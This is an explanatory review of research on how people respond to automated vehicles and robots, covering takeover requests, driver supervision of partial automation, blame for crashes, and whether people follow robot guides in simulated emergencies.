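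This suggests that a car should not turn off its collision protection as soon as the driver touches the brake, because the most dangerous moment may still be to come. It doesn't show that the drivers did worse than the automation would have, because the gap was already closing and even a perfect driver needs time to build up braking force.

Researchers don't agree on what a good takeover is. Liang and colleagues found 38 measures in use. Researchers often treat a long minimum time to collision as a sign of quality, but drivers often achieve it by braking abruptly, which is uncomfortable and could be dangerous if someone is following closely.

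### Does it help if the agent gives reasons?

An automated agent can explain why the driver should take over. *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, by Taylor, Wang and Jeon, describes a 2023 simulator experiment at Virginia Tech that tested such explanations with 30 people. Two small humanoid robots acted as the car's agents. One announced what was happening and why. The other announced only what was happening, but participants could ask it for more information. Everything the agents said was accurate for half of the participants, and about a third of it was wrong for the other half.

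Participants knew they could refuse a request, and if they did, the car avoided the obstacle by itself. They refused only 9 of 240 requests. Participants complied less often with the agent that gave only the "what" if its information was unreliable. With the agent that also gave the "why", reliability made no detectable difference to compliance. Taylor and colleagues concluded that the fuller explanations led people to trust an inaccurate agent too much.

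The order of the drives could also explain this pattern. Everyone had the agent with the fuller explanations on their first drive and the brief one on their second. By the second drive, people in the unreliable condition had already heard a whole drive's worth of mistakes. If they were losing patience, they would have complied less with whichever agent came second. There were also only nine refusals in total, so a couple of stubborn participants could have produced much of the pattern.

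People also seemed to respond faster when the agent was reliable. They took the wheel an average of 1.54 seconds after an accurate agent finished asking, and 2.45 seconds after an inaccurate one. At 120 km/h, a car travels about 30 metres in the extra time. The fuller explanation made no detectable difference to how quickly people responded. Taylor and colleagues suggest that drivers who had heard mistakes spent the extra time checking the agent's information against the road. If so, the delay was partly a good sign, because drivers should check what an unreliable source tells them if they have time.

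But this effect did not appear in a related experiment from the same laboratory. In *Happiness and high reliability develop affective trust in in-vehicle agents* (2023), by Zieger, Dong and colleagues, 48 students drove once with an accurate agent and once with an inaccurate one, which might announce heavy rain when there was fog, or roadworks three miles ahead when they were a quarter of a mile away. Drivers took an average of 3.52 seconds to take over with either agent. This experiment had a larger sample and tested each student with both agents, which normally makes a difference easier to detect, so it is doubtful that inaccurate details slow drivers down.

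That experiment was mainly about emotions. Before driving, the students spent 12 minutes writing about a happy memory, an angry memory or the previous day. Their mood had no significant effect on how often or how quickly they took over. Happy students scored 52% on questions about what was going on around the car, while angry students scored 72% and neutral students 71%. The happy students also drove more jerkily after taking over when the agent was inaccurate. However, the writing task had not made them significantly happier, and jerkiness was one of more than a dozen driving measures, so that difference could easily be chance.

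Zieger and colleagues thought their participants had complied too readily. The students were free to decline, but took over about as often as the agents asked. In both experiments, the agents' mistakes were mostly about details. If a car asks its driver to take over because of rain when the real problem is fog, she should still take over. Near-total compliance was therefore a reasonable response to these agents, and it shows little about what people would do if the request itself were wrong.

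### False alarms and missed requests

A car can ask the driver to take over when there is no need (a false alarm) or fail to ask when there is (a miss). In principle, false alarms should reduce compliance, so that the driver responds to the next request slowly or not at all, and misses should reduce reliance, so that the driver starts watching the road. The two effects may be less separate in practice, since false alarms also reduced reliance in the experiment with blurred digits.

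There is little evidence from driving, partly because researchers have often measured trust instead of behaviour. *Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2023) describes a simulator experiment with eight events. One group received eight valid requests to take the wheel, another received four valid requests and four false alarms, and the third group's car missed four of the events. Earlier studies had found that both kinds of error reduce trust. But a driver can trust her car less and still take the wheel at every request, because any request might be genuine.

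The test-track experiments offer some indirect evidence about false alarms. In the first, participants received 18 alerts with no danger in sight before the car drifted out of its lane. They responded to the strongest alert in 1.2 seconds during the drift and 1.3 seconds without it, so the earlier alerts had not made them noticeably slower. In the second experiment, the car prompted some people whenever they stopped watching the road. These people took 2.4 seconds to react in the first hour and 3.0 seconds in the second and third. Blanco and colleagues suggest that they slowed because the prompts did not signal a fault that needed correcting, though three hours on a test track might also have slowed them.

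Neither result settles whether drivers take the wheel when asked in ordinary driving. The participants were told to respond to alerts, and in the first experiment an experimenter was in the car with them. A driver alone in her own car is freer to ignore an alert after a week of false alarms.

The evidence about misses fits expectations more clearly. On the test track, people who had experienced a lane drift without an alert lost some of their trust in the automation. In the Southampton experiments, where people had to intervene about once every three minutes, some kept moving the pedals or the wheel along with the automation. The one-second reactions to the stop sign were also much faster than the 3.5 seconds an earlier study had found for an unexpected failure. de Winter and colleagues concluded that their participants were alert and ready to intervene. However, the participants had been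 warned about failures beforehand, so the misses may not fully explain their alertness. Participants also found the automation frustrating, and 18 of the 24 made negative remarks about the version that worked only at junctions.

Drivers who stop complying with takeover requests are usually making a mistake, because a needless takeover does far less harm than ignoring a genuine request. It is sensible to stop relying on the car after it repeatedly fails to request a needed takeover, but this defeats the purpose of conditional automation, because a driver who has to keep watching the road might as well be in a Level 2 car. Manufacturers therefore have good reason to accept some false alarms to avoid misses, as long as drivers keep responding. It is still unclear how many false alarms drivers will tolerate before they stop.

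## Do drivers keep watching the road when told to?

Drivers of supervised cars mostly keep their eyes on the road and a hand on the wheel if the car keeps reminding them to, but they may still fail to act when the car makes a mistake. In two test-track experiments, more than a quarter of the drivers hit an obstacle while looking at it. On real roads, drivers tend to do more things besides driving as they get used to the automation.

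### Watching for hours while nothing happens

An instruction to supervise applies for the whole drive, whereas a takeover request requires one action, and the driver knows within seconds whether she has done it. On most drives, the supervision turns out to be unnecessary. Guy Mangiamele, whose firm tests car technology, said of Tesla's supervised system that "at some point it's going to get something wrong", perhaps after 500 or 1,000 miles, according to Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer*. At that rate, a driver who covers 30 miles a day would have to step in once every two to five weeks. She can't know which day that will be, so she has to watch carefully every day.

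Watching the road is dull, and looking away usually has no consequences. Each time a driver reads a message and nothing goes wrong, she has a little more reason to think that reading messages is safe. Her experience is misleading because it includes so few of the rare events that require her to intervene.

Much more training might not solve the problem, since highly trained pilots have it too. Casner and Hutchins (2019), in *What Do We Tell the Drivers*, observed that automation sometimes made it harder for pilots to pay attention and often introduced distractions.

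### Drivers who hit what they were looking at

Trent Victor, Emma Tivesten and their colleagues reported three test-track experiments with 106 drivers in *Automation expectation mismatch* (2018). In two of them, 76 people sat at the wheel of a Volvo that followed another car almost perfectly for half an hour at up to 70 km/h. These were Wizard-of-Oz studies, with a safety driver in the back seat.

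The researchers told participants to supervise the car continuously and intervene when necessary. They gave examples of things the car could not handle, including objects in the lane, and 60 of the 76 people learned about these limits in classroom training. Anyone who looked away for too long or too often got a message to look ahead. Thirty people also had to keep their hands on the wheel, and got a reminder if they let go for more than five seconds.

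At the end of the half-hour, the car in front swerved out of the lane, revealing a bin bag or an inflatable car about 60 metres, or three seconds, ahead. Participants could have glimpsed the obstacle eight seconds earlier, as they came over a crest, before the car in front hid it again. The automation did not brake, steer or warn them.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues later reviewed the video of these drives in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (2021). Of the 30 people who had to hold the wheel, 28 were doing so 13.5 seconds before the obstacle. All but one of the 76 drivers looked at the road throughout the last two seconds. Even so, 21 people hit the obstacle. None of them braked, about half never started to steer, and about a third never touched the wheel.

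They had enough time to avoid the obstacle. At 70 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 29 metres before the brakes go on, and can still stop in time by braking at about 0.6 g. The other 55 people steered around the obstacle, and six of them also braked.

| | People | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Had to keep hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| Did not have to | 46 | 12 (26%) |
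| Obstacle was a car | 30 | 8 (27%) |
| Obstacle was a bag | 46 | 13 (28%) |
| Reported high trust afterwards | 46 | 21 (46%) |
| Reported medium trust | 4 | 0 |
| Reported low trust | 26 | 0 |

Requiring hands on the wheel made no detectable difference to crashes or to how early people steered. The groups were so small that the rule could still have prevented a moderate share of crashes, but it clearly did not come close to preventing all of them.

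### Were they waiting for the car to act?

Victor and colleagues' explanation is that the drivers kept expecting the car to deal with the obstacle until it was too late. After the drive, 95% of those who had crashed said they had expected the car to act, although the researchers had told them it could not deal with objects in the lane. Everyone who crashed also reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the situation.

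These answers are weaker evidence than they seem, because people gave them after the event, and drivers who had hit the bin bag could have said they trusted the car as an excuse. Pipkorn and colleagues also warn against treating high trust as the cause of the crashes. Trust can't fully explain them, because 25 of the 46 high-trust drivers avoided the obstacle.

The video is more convincing because it doesn't depend on what people remembered or wanted to admit. High-trust and low-trust drivers first showed surprise at about the same time, typically 7.5 seconds before reaching the obstacle, so both groups had apparently noticed something odd. But low-trust drivers typically began to steer 1.9 seconds before reaching it, and high-trust drivers only 1.1 seconds before.

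Inattention earlier in the drive is another plausible explanation for the crashes. Shortly before the obstacle first came into view, the people who later crashed were looking at the road about 70% of the time, compared with about 86% for the others. In an earlier analysis of the same experiments, 70% of those who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead during the half-hour. Some of them may have missed the obstacle when it first appeared and had only three seconds to make sense of what they saw. Both explanations could be true, since people who expect the car to cope have less reason to watch the road.

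Drivers may also have thought the obstacles were harmless. That could explain why they ran over the bin bag, but it would explain why they hit the car just as often only if they could tell it was inflatable. Or, like the participants in the cardboard-box experiment, they may have been counting on the people in the back seat (here a safety driver and a test leader) to prevent a crash. The experiments can't rule this out, and it would make people less likely to intervene than on a real road.

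In *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, a study for the US government, Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021) tested the importance of expectations by randomly varying the training they gave 96 drivers in Virginia. The training overstated the capability of the car's steering for some drivers, understated it for others, and described it accurately for the rest. The participants drove on public roads and then on a test track, where the researchers asked them to text or watch a video on some runs. Halfway through the track session, the car either drifted out of its lane or came upon a slow vehicle that had been hidden from view.

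People whose training had raised their expectations of the car took their hands off the wheel more on public roads, regardless of how capable the car was. Their training had no detectable effect on how quickly they responded to a surprise, which is some evidence against the idea that expectations cause late reactions. But with two different surprises and four combinations of training and car, only about 12 people experienced each version. Participants had also driven the car for some time before the surprise, and that experience may have mattered more than their training.

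Several drivers in that study were looking at the slow vehicle but did not brake, saying they wanted to "see what the car would do". This is direct evidence of the waiting that Victor and colleagues described, though here it was not clearly a mistake, because the car's cruise control could slow down for a vehicle ahead. But waiting uses up the time a driver would need to brake herself, and in Sweden the same behaviour led to a crash.

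*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, reports a milder delay that waiting may also explain. People supervising the automation made their first manoeuvre later than people driving manually, and with less time left before a collision. Most of the manual drivers acted before a hazard had fully developed. Someone supervising a car has a reason to wait, since the car might be about to slow down anyway.

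After the single surprise failure in Virginia, participants kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel more than before, but their reported trust in the car did not fall significantly. A questionnaire alone would therefore have missed the failure's effect on their behavior.

### Feeling in control

Drivers' sense of control is no better a guide to whether they are ready to act. After each drive in the Delft simulator, George and colleagues asked their 24 participants to rate from 1 to 10 whether they had enough control over the car. A stronger sense of control went with slower reactions when the car headed for a motorcyclist, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

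Another result counts against complacency as a possible reason. On half of the automated drives, the driver and the automation could turn the wheel together. On the other half, the automation gave way when the driver pushed on the wheel and resumed soon after the driver stopped. People felt more in control when they shared the wheel, and they also reacted faster. If feeling in control made people complacent, they should have reacted more slowly when sharing it.

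George and colleagues suggest that a late reaction may cause the sense of control rather than result from it. A driver who reacts late has to make a large correction, which feels more like being in charge than a small one does. This is plausible because people gave their ratings after the drive. But the result could also be chance. It was one of 15 predicted links between ratings and behaviour, and if none were real, there would still be roughly a one in five chance of at least one result this strong.

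So it would be risky to rely on a driver's word that she is in control. The participants had only about 14 minutes of experimental driving, and they knew that failures were possible. The problem could be larger in a driver who has felt in control for two years without having to demonstrate it.

### A month with Autopilot

To see how supervision changes with experience, researchers have to follow drivers for weeks on real roads. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit, did this with MIT's AgeLab. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) gave 14 people who had never used partial automation a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Each had half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour of training on the road.

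Tesla's Autopilot checked that the driver's hands were on the wheel by sensing whether the driver was turning it slightly. If it sensed nothing for a while, it displayed a message and a flashing blue light. If the driver still did nothing, it began to beep. At the last stage, the car sounded a continuous tone, slowed down, and locked the driver out of automated steering for the rest of the trip.

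The participants drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 alerts, or about one every three miles. Of these alerts, 98% ended at the first stage.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that ended at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Alerts that went further, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts, all drivers together | 9 | 1 |

Drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road before the car did something unpleasant. In the seconds around a first-stage alert, the share of time with both hands off the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week 4 than in week 1. The shares of time spent looking away from the road and on tasks unrelated to driving each rose by 9 points. Drivers put a hand back on the wheel about as quickly as before, in a little under three seconds, but let go about a second sooner after the alert ended.

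Mueller and colleagues regard this as evidence that strong safeguards can shape safer behaviour. They are right about the long lapses, which became much rarer. But drivers also spent more time on other things around the alerts, even as they got better at meeting the system's requirements. A manufacturer that counted only serious warnings would wrongly conclude that its customers were supervising better.

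The researchers analysed video only from around the alerts, so they don't know how attentive people were during the rest of each trip. Both the car and Autopilot were new to participants, and there was no comparison group with different alerts. One driver was responsible for 12 of the 16 lockouts. That driver tried to turn Autopilot back on after three of the lockouts, once within two seconds, which shows that a penalty can have little effect on some people.

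Drivers also relaxed with experience in other studies on real roads. In AAA's *Trust but Verify*, warnings to pay attention became more frequent over six to eight weeks. In an earlier IIHS study, drivers of a Volvo were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel with the automation as without it by the end of a month, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. In a newer Volvo study, one of three groups had less room to get worse because it was distracted for more than 30% of the time throughout the month, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*.

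### What can a car tell about its driver?

A car can check where the driver's hands and eyes are, but not whether she is ready to intervene. Hand position is an especially poor guide to readiness. In the Autopilot study, drivers already had at least one hand on the wheel at the start of 52% of the first-stage alerts and eight of the nine lockouts for which the video was clear enough to tell. The sensor did not detect these hands because they were resting on the wheel without turning it. Drivers also stopped some alerts by nudging the wheel with a knee or another part of the body.

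Trying to satisfy the sensor can cause problems. Drivers interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* said they forgot to nudge the wheel while on the phone, and accidentally switched Autopilot off while trying to prove they were holding the wheel. The first-stage alert also drew people's eyes away from the road because it appeared on the central screen. They looked at the road 77% of the time just before the alert and 56% during it.

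An eye-tracking camera is better, and would probably have caught many of these drivers looking away. But everyone who crashed in Sweden had looked at the road in the final seconds. Tivesten and colleagues also found that not all the drivers who crashed had looked away too much beforehand. Responding slowly to reminders and staring fixedly at the centre of the road were also signs of higher risk. A camera that checks only whether drivers are looking ahead would not detect a fixed stare as a problem.

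How quickly a driver responds to reminders may be a more useful measure, because it tests whether she reacts. When her responses slow, the car could lengthen its following distance or switch to shorter stretches of automation. She might learn to answer reminders as automatically as Autopilot users learned to nudge the wheel, so the test would have to vary. Even then, answering a reminder is easier than noticing that the car has failed to detect a bin bag.

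A monitoring rule rewards whatever the monitor can detect, so a driver who obeys it completely may be watching closely, daydreaming with her eyes open or waiting to see what the car will do. Her employer, her insurer and the car's manufacturer would see the same good record in each case. An organisation that relies on a human supervisor therefore needs to know how often she catches mistakes, which it can learn only from real or staged mistakes.

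There are still reasons to keep the rules. Holding the wheel makes it harder to use a phone, and it might help when the car suddenly steers the wrong way, because the driver can resist by reflex. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers who had ignored visual reminders were more likely to correct a lane drift if the car then required them to hold the wheel. The Autopilot warnings also reduced long lapses of attention, which are dangerous whatever else the driver is thinking.

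### What regulators and safety raters require

Regulators have mostly focused on whether drivers keep their hands on the wheel. When Pipkorn and colleagues were writing, European rules required a visual warning after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel and an audible one after 30, while most US states did not specifically prohibit hands-free driving. The results from Sweden suggest that neither approach addresses drivers who look at a danger and wait.

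According to Mueller and colleagues, the US road safety regulator's guidance on how driver assistance should communicate with the driver was almost a decade out of date by 2024. The regulator had begun a multi-year study of how safeguards work in practice. That year, IIHS began its own ratings of the safeguards in partial automation to encourage manufacturers to improve them.

However, these ratings do not count towards the institute's best-known award. IIHS's *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026) says that, as of September, the award required good crash-test results, adequate headlights, and systems that prevent collisions with pedestrians and other vehicles. It did not require driver monitoring, so the Tesla Model Y, which won the award that month, would have qualified regardless of how well it monitored its driver.

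There is a case for safety awards leaving out how well a car keeps its driver engaged, because the car protects its occupants in a crash whether or not they use its automation. But buyers may take a top safety award to cover the whole car, and the omission will be harder to justify as more models offer supervised automation on ordinary streets. Rivian, for instance, is preparing a hands-free Level 2 system that can drive from point to point on any well-marked street, according to Carscoops.

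### Who gets the blame?

Carscoops also reports that the driver of a Level 2 car is solely legally liable for a crash. Ordinary people seem inclined to agree when both the driver and the car have made a mistake. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car under shared control killed a pedestrian. People mostly blamed the one that had made an error when only the human or only the machine had, but they blamed the machine less when both had.

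The crashes in Sweden were of this second kind, since the car failed to avoid an obstacle and the driver didn't make up for it. Awad and colleagues worried that juries would therefore be too lenient towards faulty automation, giving manufacturers less reason to fix it. But the participants judged short written stories, whereas a real jury would hear evidence about how the system worked and what the manufacturer had promised.

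Drivers also appear to accept responsibility. In Delft, the researchers told participants that they were responsible, and participants gave high ratings for feeling responsible with both versions of the automation. George and colleagues find this troubling because the automation's flaws may have made that responsibility harder to fulfil. They cite evidence that observers blame drivers of partly automated cars even for crashes the drivers couldn't have prevented.

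A driver who looks at an obstacle and does nothing has made a mistake by the standard that applied at the imaginary junctions, because she could have known that the car was wrong and her job was to step in. But about a quarter of trained, reminded and apparently sober adults made the same mistake after half an hour. When a mistake is that common, blaming each driver does little to prevent the next crash. A manufacturer that knows how common it is can change the car, and it seems reasonable to hold the manufacturer partly responsible if it doesn't.

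### Do supervised cars crash less?

Manufacturers argue that supervised automation makes driving safer. Tesla has described its system as "a guardian angel for you, and others on the road". The argument is strongest if the human and the machine make different mistakes, since each can then catch some of the other's. US government researchers have attributed the critical reason for 94% of crashes to drivers, but automation wouldn't necessarily prevent all of those crashes, because it would make some mistakes of its own.

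There is good evidence for part of this case. Mueller and colleagues cite research showing that automatic emergency braking and lane departure warnings prevent some types of crash. But these functions work while the human is driving, so we can't infer much from their benefits about whether continuous automation adds any. Mueller and colleagues class partial automation as a convenience feature whose net effect on safety still needs assessment.

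Individual stories suggest both benefits and risks of relying on driver-assistance systems. A 72-year-old Tesla owner who has trouble seeing at night told the New York Times that her car had prevented her from hitting a pedestrian. Kyle Shanahan, an American football coach who had used Tesla's system for years, bent down to pick up his phone because he wrongly thought the system was on. His car veered into oncoming traffic, leaving him with broken bones and a concussion.

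Shanahan's crash shows how difficult it is to measure the effect of supervised automation on safety. The system was off, so a count of crashes that happened while it was on would omit this one, even though years of using it may have contributed to his mistake. Comparing crashes per mile can also mislead, because most of these systems work mainly on motorways, which have the lowest rate of fatal crashes of any type of road. A supervised car could therefore have fewer crashes per mile than the average car without preventing any.

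In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found that driverless Waymo taxis had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years, and hit the back of another vehicle 91% less often. This is strong evidence that automation can drive safely, but Teoh and colleagues restrict the result to the driverless operation they studied. The safety of a supervised car also depends on how well its driver catches its mistakes.

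Better automation doesn't necessarily make a supervised car safer, because the driver may become less attentive as the car improves. Crashes due to the car's mistakes depend on two things:

crashes per mile = (serious mistakes per mile) × (share of mistakes the driver fails to catch).

In a made-up example, a car makes a serious mistake every 1,000 miles and its driver misses one in 100, so she crashes once every 100,000 miles. An update then makes the mistakes ten times rarer, but she relaxes and misses one in five. She now crashes once every 50,000 miles, twice as often as before. If she had missed only one in 20, the update would have halved her crashes. Nobody has good figures for the share of mistakes that drivers miss on real roads, and without them it is impossible to say which supervised cars are getting safer.

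If a car makes mistakes rarely enough, it hardly matters whether the driver catches them. The danger is greatest when a car is reliable enough to be boring but still needs its driver. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest designing supervised cars so that drivers trust the system enough to use it, but not so much that they fail to respond. They note, for example, that drivers would probably trust a car less, and steer more, if it kept to its lane less precisely. Manufacturers seem unlikely to advertise this, and a car that wanders in its lane has risks of its own.

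Another option is to swap the two jobs, so that the human drives and the automation steps in only when an eye tracker detects that she is distracted. De Winter and others at Delft tested this design in a simulator with 91 people. The car doesn't indicate when the backup is active, so that she has less reason to rely on it. She might still come to rely on it after realising it had saved her a few times. But driving, unlike watching, would give her something to do for the whole journey.

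## Do passengers follow a machine's instructions in an emergency?

People often follow a robot's directions out of a building, and in one recent experiment more than half followed a robot towards a fire or gunfire. It is much less clear whether passengers would also obey a driverless taxi. They have no wheel or pedals, so they can't take over if the taxi catches fire or drives into a flood. The taxi can stop, unlock its doors and tell them what to do, but they have to decide whether to follow its instructions.

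### Emergencies in a virtual taxi

Researchers at Loughborough University in England used virtual reality to put 91 adults and children through emergencies in a self-driving taxi. *Study looks at how different people respond to self-driving car emergencies* (Burnett, 2026) lists five scenarios: another passenger needing urgent medical help, a fire in the taxi, floodwater on the route, a crash involving the taxi, and someone on the street trying to open the door. The Department for Transport funded the study, and the researchers have sent their findings to the government.

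A project led by Clare Mutzenich found that many vulnerable passengers will need reassurance. Gender, age and disability influenced how confidently people could act or seek help, and the obstacles they faced involved both practical matters and how safe they felt. Mutzenich argues that without a human driver, the automated system has to do more to support people. The published advice is a general recommendation to design for a wide range of needs.

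Neither Burnett nor Loughborough University's *Using VR to understand how people react when self-driving taxis go wrong* reports what the taxi told its passengers, or how many of them stayed put, got out or called for help. The study therefore helps show which passengers a taxi company should plan for, but not whether they obey. Asking people what they would do is a poor substitute for observing them. Wagner, a robotics researcher at Penn State, notes in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021) that people's recorded movements in simulated evacuations often conflicted with what they said they had done.

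The finding about vulnerable passengers would also make it harder to count who obeyed. If the taxi tells everyone to get out, a wheelchair user who can't leave without help or a deaf passenger who missed a spoken instruction may stay inside without having refused. If it tells everyone to stay inside, a child too frightened to move would appear to obey. An experimenter would need to know what each passenger understood and was able to do.

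### Following a robot that got lost

The evidence from buildings is more definite. Wagner, Borenstein and Howard (2018), in *Overtrust in the Robotic Age*, named emergencies and self-driving cars as two areas where overtrust in robots might soon become a problem, and an emergency in a driverless taxi falls into both.

The best-known experiment took place at Georgia Tech. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), 42 volunteers, most of them college students, followed a robot to a conference room to fill in a survey and read an article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. For some volunteers, it went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice before going to the right one. For several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter told them it had broken down.

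The researchers then closed the door and filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit up, pointing to an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the way they had come in.

All 26 volunteers in the main experiment followed the robot. Another 16 people took part in smaller tests of different kinds of failure. The lead researcher, Paul Robinette, told R&D World that 37 of the 42 followed the robot's instructions, two waited beside it for more, and three left by the marked exit. The institute quoted him as saying that all of the volunteers followed the robot, which is true of the main experiment but not of all 42 people.

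Half of the 26 participants had watched the robot get lost a few minutes earlier, and the other half had seen it perform well. Everyone in both groups followed it. For the 13 who had seen it fail, that result is compatible with a true compliance rate as low as 75%. So the experiment shows that seeing the robot fail did not stop most people from following it, but it could easily have missed a moderate loss of trust.

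### Had it failed at a different job?

Security writer Bruce Schneier discussed the experiment in *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (2016). A reader objected in the comments that the robot was labeled as a guide for emergencies and had failed only at a secondary function, taking someone to a meeting. The reader thought a proper test would have had two emergencies, with the robot failing in the first.

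Another reader replied that leading people from one place to another is the same task whether or not there is a fire, and that a robot unable to find a conference room should not inspire confidence in its ability to find an exit. A third compared the robot to satellite navigation, which can get one route wrong and the next one right. The researchers themselves wrote only that the robot had made mistakes in "a related task", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*

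The reply seems right about what people should have concluded, since most of the skills involved are the same. But people may actually have thought the way the objection describes. The only way the researchers found to stop people following the robot was to have it make mistakes during the emergency itself. Even then, some followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

A more serious problem with calling the main result overtrust is that the robot may have been right. It pointed to a real exit, and the smoke was in the hallway that led back to the entrance. One of Schneier's readers similarly noted that people learn all their lives not to walk into smoke. Georgia Tech Research Institute also mentions research showing that people in emergencies sometimes ignore a nearby exit in favour of the entrance they know, so a robot that could break this habit would save lives.

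Robinette's team considered other explanations. The volunteers might have felt they were in no real danger, followed out of politeness, or thought they had to follow to finish the experiment.

### Towards the fire

The University of California, Merced, study that made the news in December 2026 avoids several of these problems. According to *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다* (홍, 2026), about 300 university students wore virtual reality headsets and faced either a fire or a gunman. They started in a virtual copy of the real laboratory, which included even the red stapler on the desk. In the fire, a device around the neck gave off the smell of smoke and a heater blew warm air. In the shooting, they heard screams and breaking glass.

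Before the emergency, a robot showed participants around, lost its way twice and admitted its mistakes. When the emergency began, the robot announced it and asked them to follow. Of those it tried to lead, 59% followed it past a safe exit or hiding place towards the flames or gunfire, and 41% refused to follow.

| What the robot did | Students who went towards the danger |
|---|---|
| Humanoid robot led the way | 69% |
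| Less humanlike robot led the way | 49% |
| Robot switched itself off | 0% |

The last row is the most informative because it shows what students did when their robot switched itself off. They all fled to safety or hid, so they did not need a guide. The Georgia Tech study had no such comparison because all 42 volunteers found the robot in the smoke.

The students also had good reason to know that they could leave without the robot. *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier version of the set-up. During a calm visit to a first building, the robot encouraged participants to explore on their own, then had them lead it out by any exit they liked. It told them that they could also use any visible exit in the later building. When the shooting started there, they saw other people escape through nearby exits, and they could have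 hidden behind a large whiteboard. If the 2026 experiment kept these features, it would be hard to argue that people followed the robot because they thought the experiment required it.

The objection that the tasks differ still applies in part, because the robot made its two wrong turns during a peaceful tour. But anyone who could see flames ahead and an exit to one side could decide whether to follow the robot without considering its record.

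The Merced students were more cautious than the Georgia Tech volunteers, nearly all of whom followed the robot. This makes sense if people weigh a machine's directions against what they can see, because the robot in Atlanta pointed away from the smoke, while the one in Merced led people towards the danger. Similarly, drivers at the Danish junction braked much more often when the car's voice denied that there was traffic they could plainly see. Even so, visible danger deterred fewer than half of the Merced students.

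The 20-point difference between the robots is probably real. If each of the three conditions had about 100 students, chance would produce a gap this large about three times in a thousand. The difference is stronger evidence that human likeness matters than most earlier obedience studies provided. However, the robots may have differed in other ways. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues, 2022) compared a full humanoid with a pair of arms mounted on a small wheeled base. People might follow the humanoid because it is bigger or looks more expensive.

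Students who generally liked robots were also more likely to follow. According to 홍, the researchers think extreme stress narrows people's attention and strengthens their instinct to stick with others, which becomes a trap when they regard a fallible machine as a well-meaning companion. Colin Holbrook, who runs the laboratory, is also interested in whether people stop feeling responsible once a robot is "in charge", according to UC Merced's *How I AI*. That would resemble Milgram's agentic state. Both explanations are interpretations, and the difference between the robots doesn't establish which is right.

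### Leading and pointing

A self-driving taxi can't walk its passengers to safety, and this may matter a great deal. Wagner describes an online experiment in which participants saw an emergency on screen. Either one robot led them to an exit, or a series of stationary robots pointed the way. Some participants had seen the robot make a mistake beforehand, and some saw a crowd running in the opposite direction.

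| | Followed a robot that led | Followed robots that pointed |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, crowd running the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake, crowd running the other way | under 12% | 3% |

A sizeable share of people still followed the robot leading them if it had made an earlier mistake or if there was a crowd, but hardly anyone did when both were true. Perhaps people overlook a robot's earlier mistake until something else gives them a reason to doubt the robot. The mistake was a navigation error outside the emergency, and some people evidently thought it was relevant, which also bears on the Georgia Tech dispute.

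A taxi that tells its passengers to get out and walk to the next emergency exit in a tunnel is closer to the robots that pointed. If the result carries over, many passengers will not go where the taxi tells them, especially if people from other cars are running the other way. They may be right not to, since those people might have seen where the fire is. But a taxi passenger has often been alone with the car for some time and has no crowd to follow, so the taxi's voice should have more influence. The result also comes from a study on a computer screen, and people may behave differently in a smoky tunnel.

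*Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) found that explanations made people more likely to follow a robot whose directions went against the movement of a crowd. A self-driving taxi could similarly tell its passengers to stay inside because a lorry is approaching from behind. But a persuasive reason could also keep people obeying an instruction after it is no longer sensible, as with the talking car in the fog at Ulm.

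### "Stay inside" or "get out"?

In most of the emergencies that the Loughborough team staged, either instruction could be fatal.

| Emergency | Staying inside could be fatal if | Getting out could be fatal if |
|---|---|---|
| Fire in the taxi | smoke is filling the cabin | the taxi has stopped in fast traffic |
| Flood | the water is rising and will soon hold the doors shut | the current can sweep a person away |
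| Collision | another vehicle is about to hit the wreck | traffic is still passing |
| Stranger at the door | the stranger has come to warn of a fire | the stranger is violent |

A passenger may smell smoke before any sensor detects it, while the taxi's rear cameras may show a lorry that the passenger can't see. Instructions are most useful when people can't judge the situation for themselves, but then they also can't catch a mistake. In Merced, participants could judge the situation perfectly well, so advice could hardly have helped them, and it did a lot of harm when it was wrong.

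In a made-up example, taxis tell 1,000 lone passengers to stay inside, which is the right instruction for 950 of them. One in ten of those who get out when they should stay die, as do half of those who stay when they should get out. Everyone else survives.

| How passengers respond | Deaths |
|---|---|
| All stay | 25 |
| All get out | 95 |
| 59% stay and 41% get out, whether or not the taxi is right | about 54 |
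| All stay unless they can see that the taxi is wrong (half of the 50 wrong cases) | about 12 |

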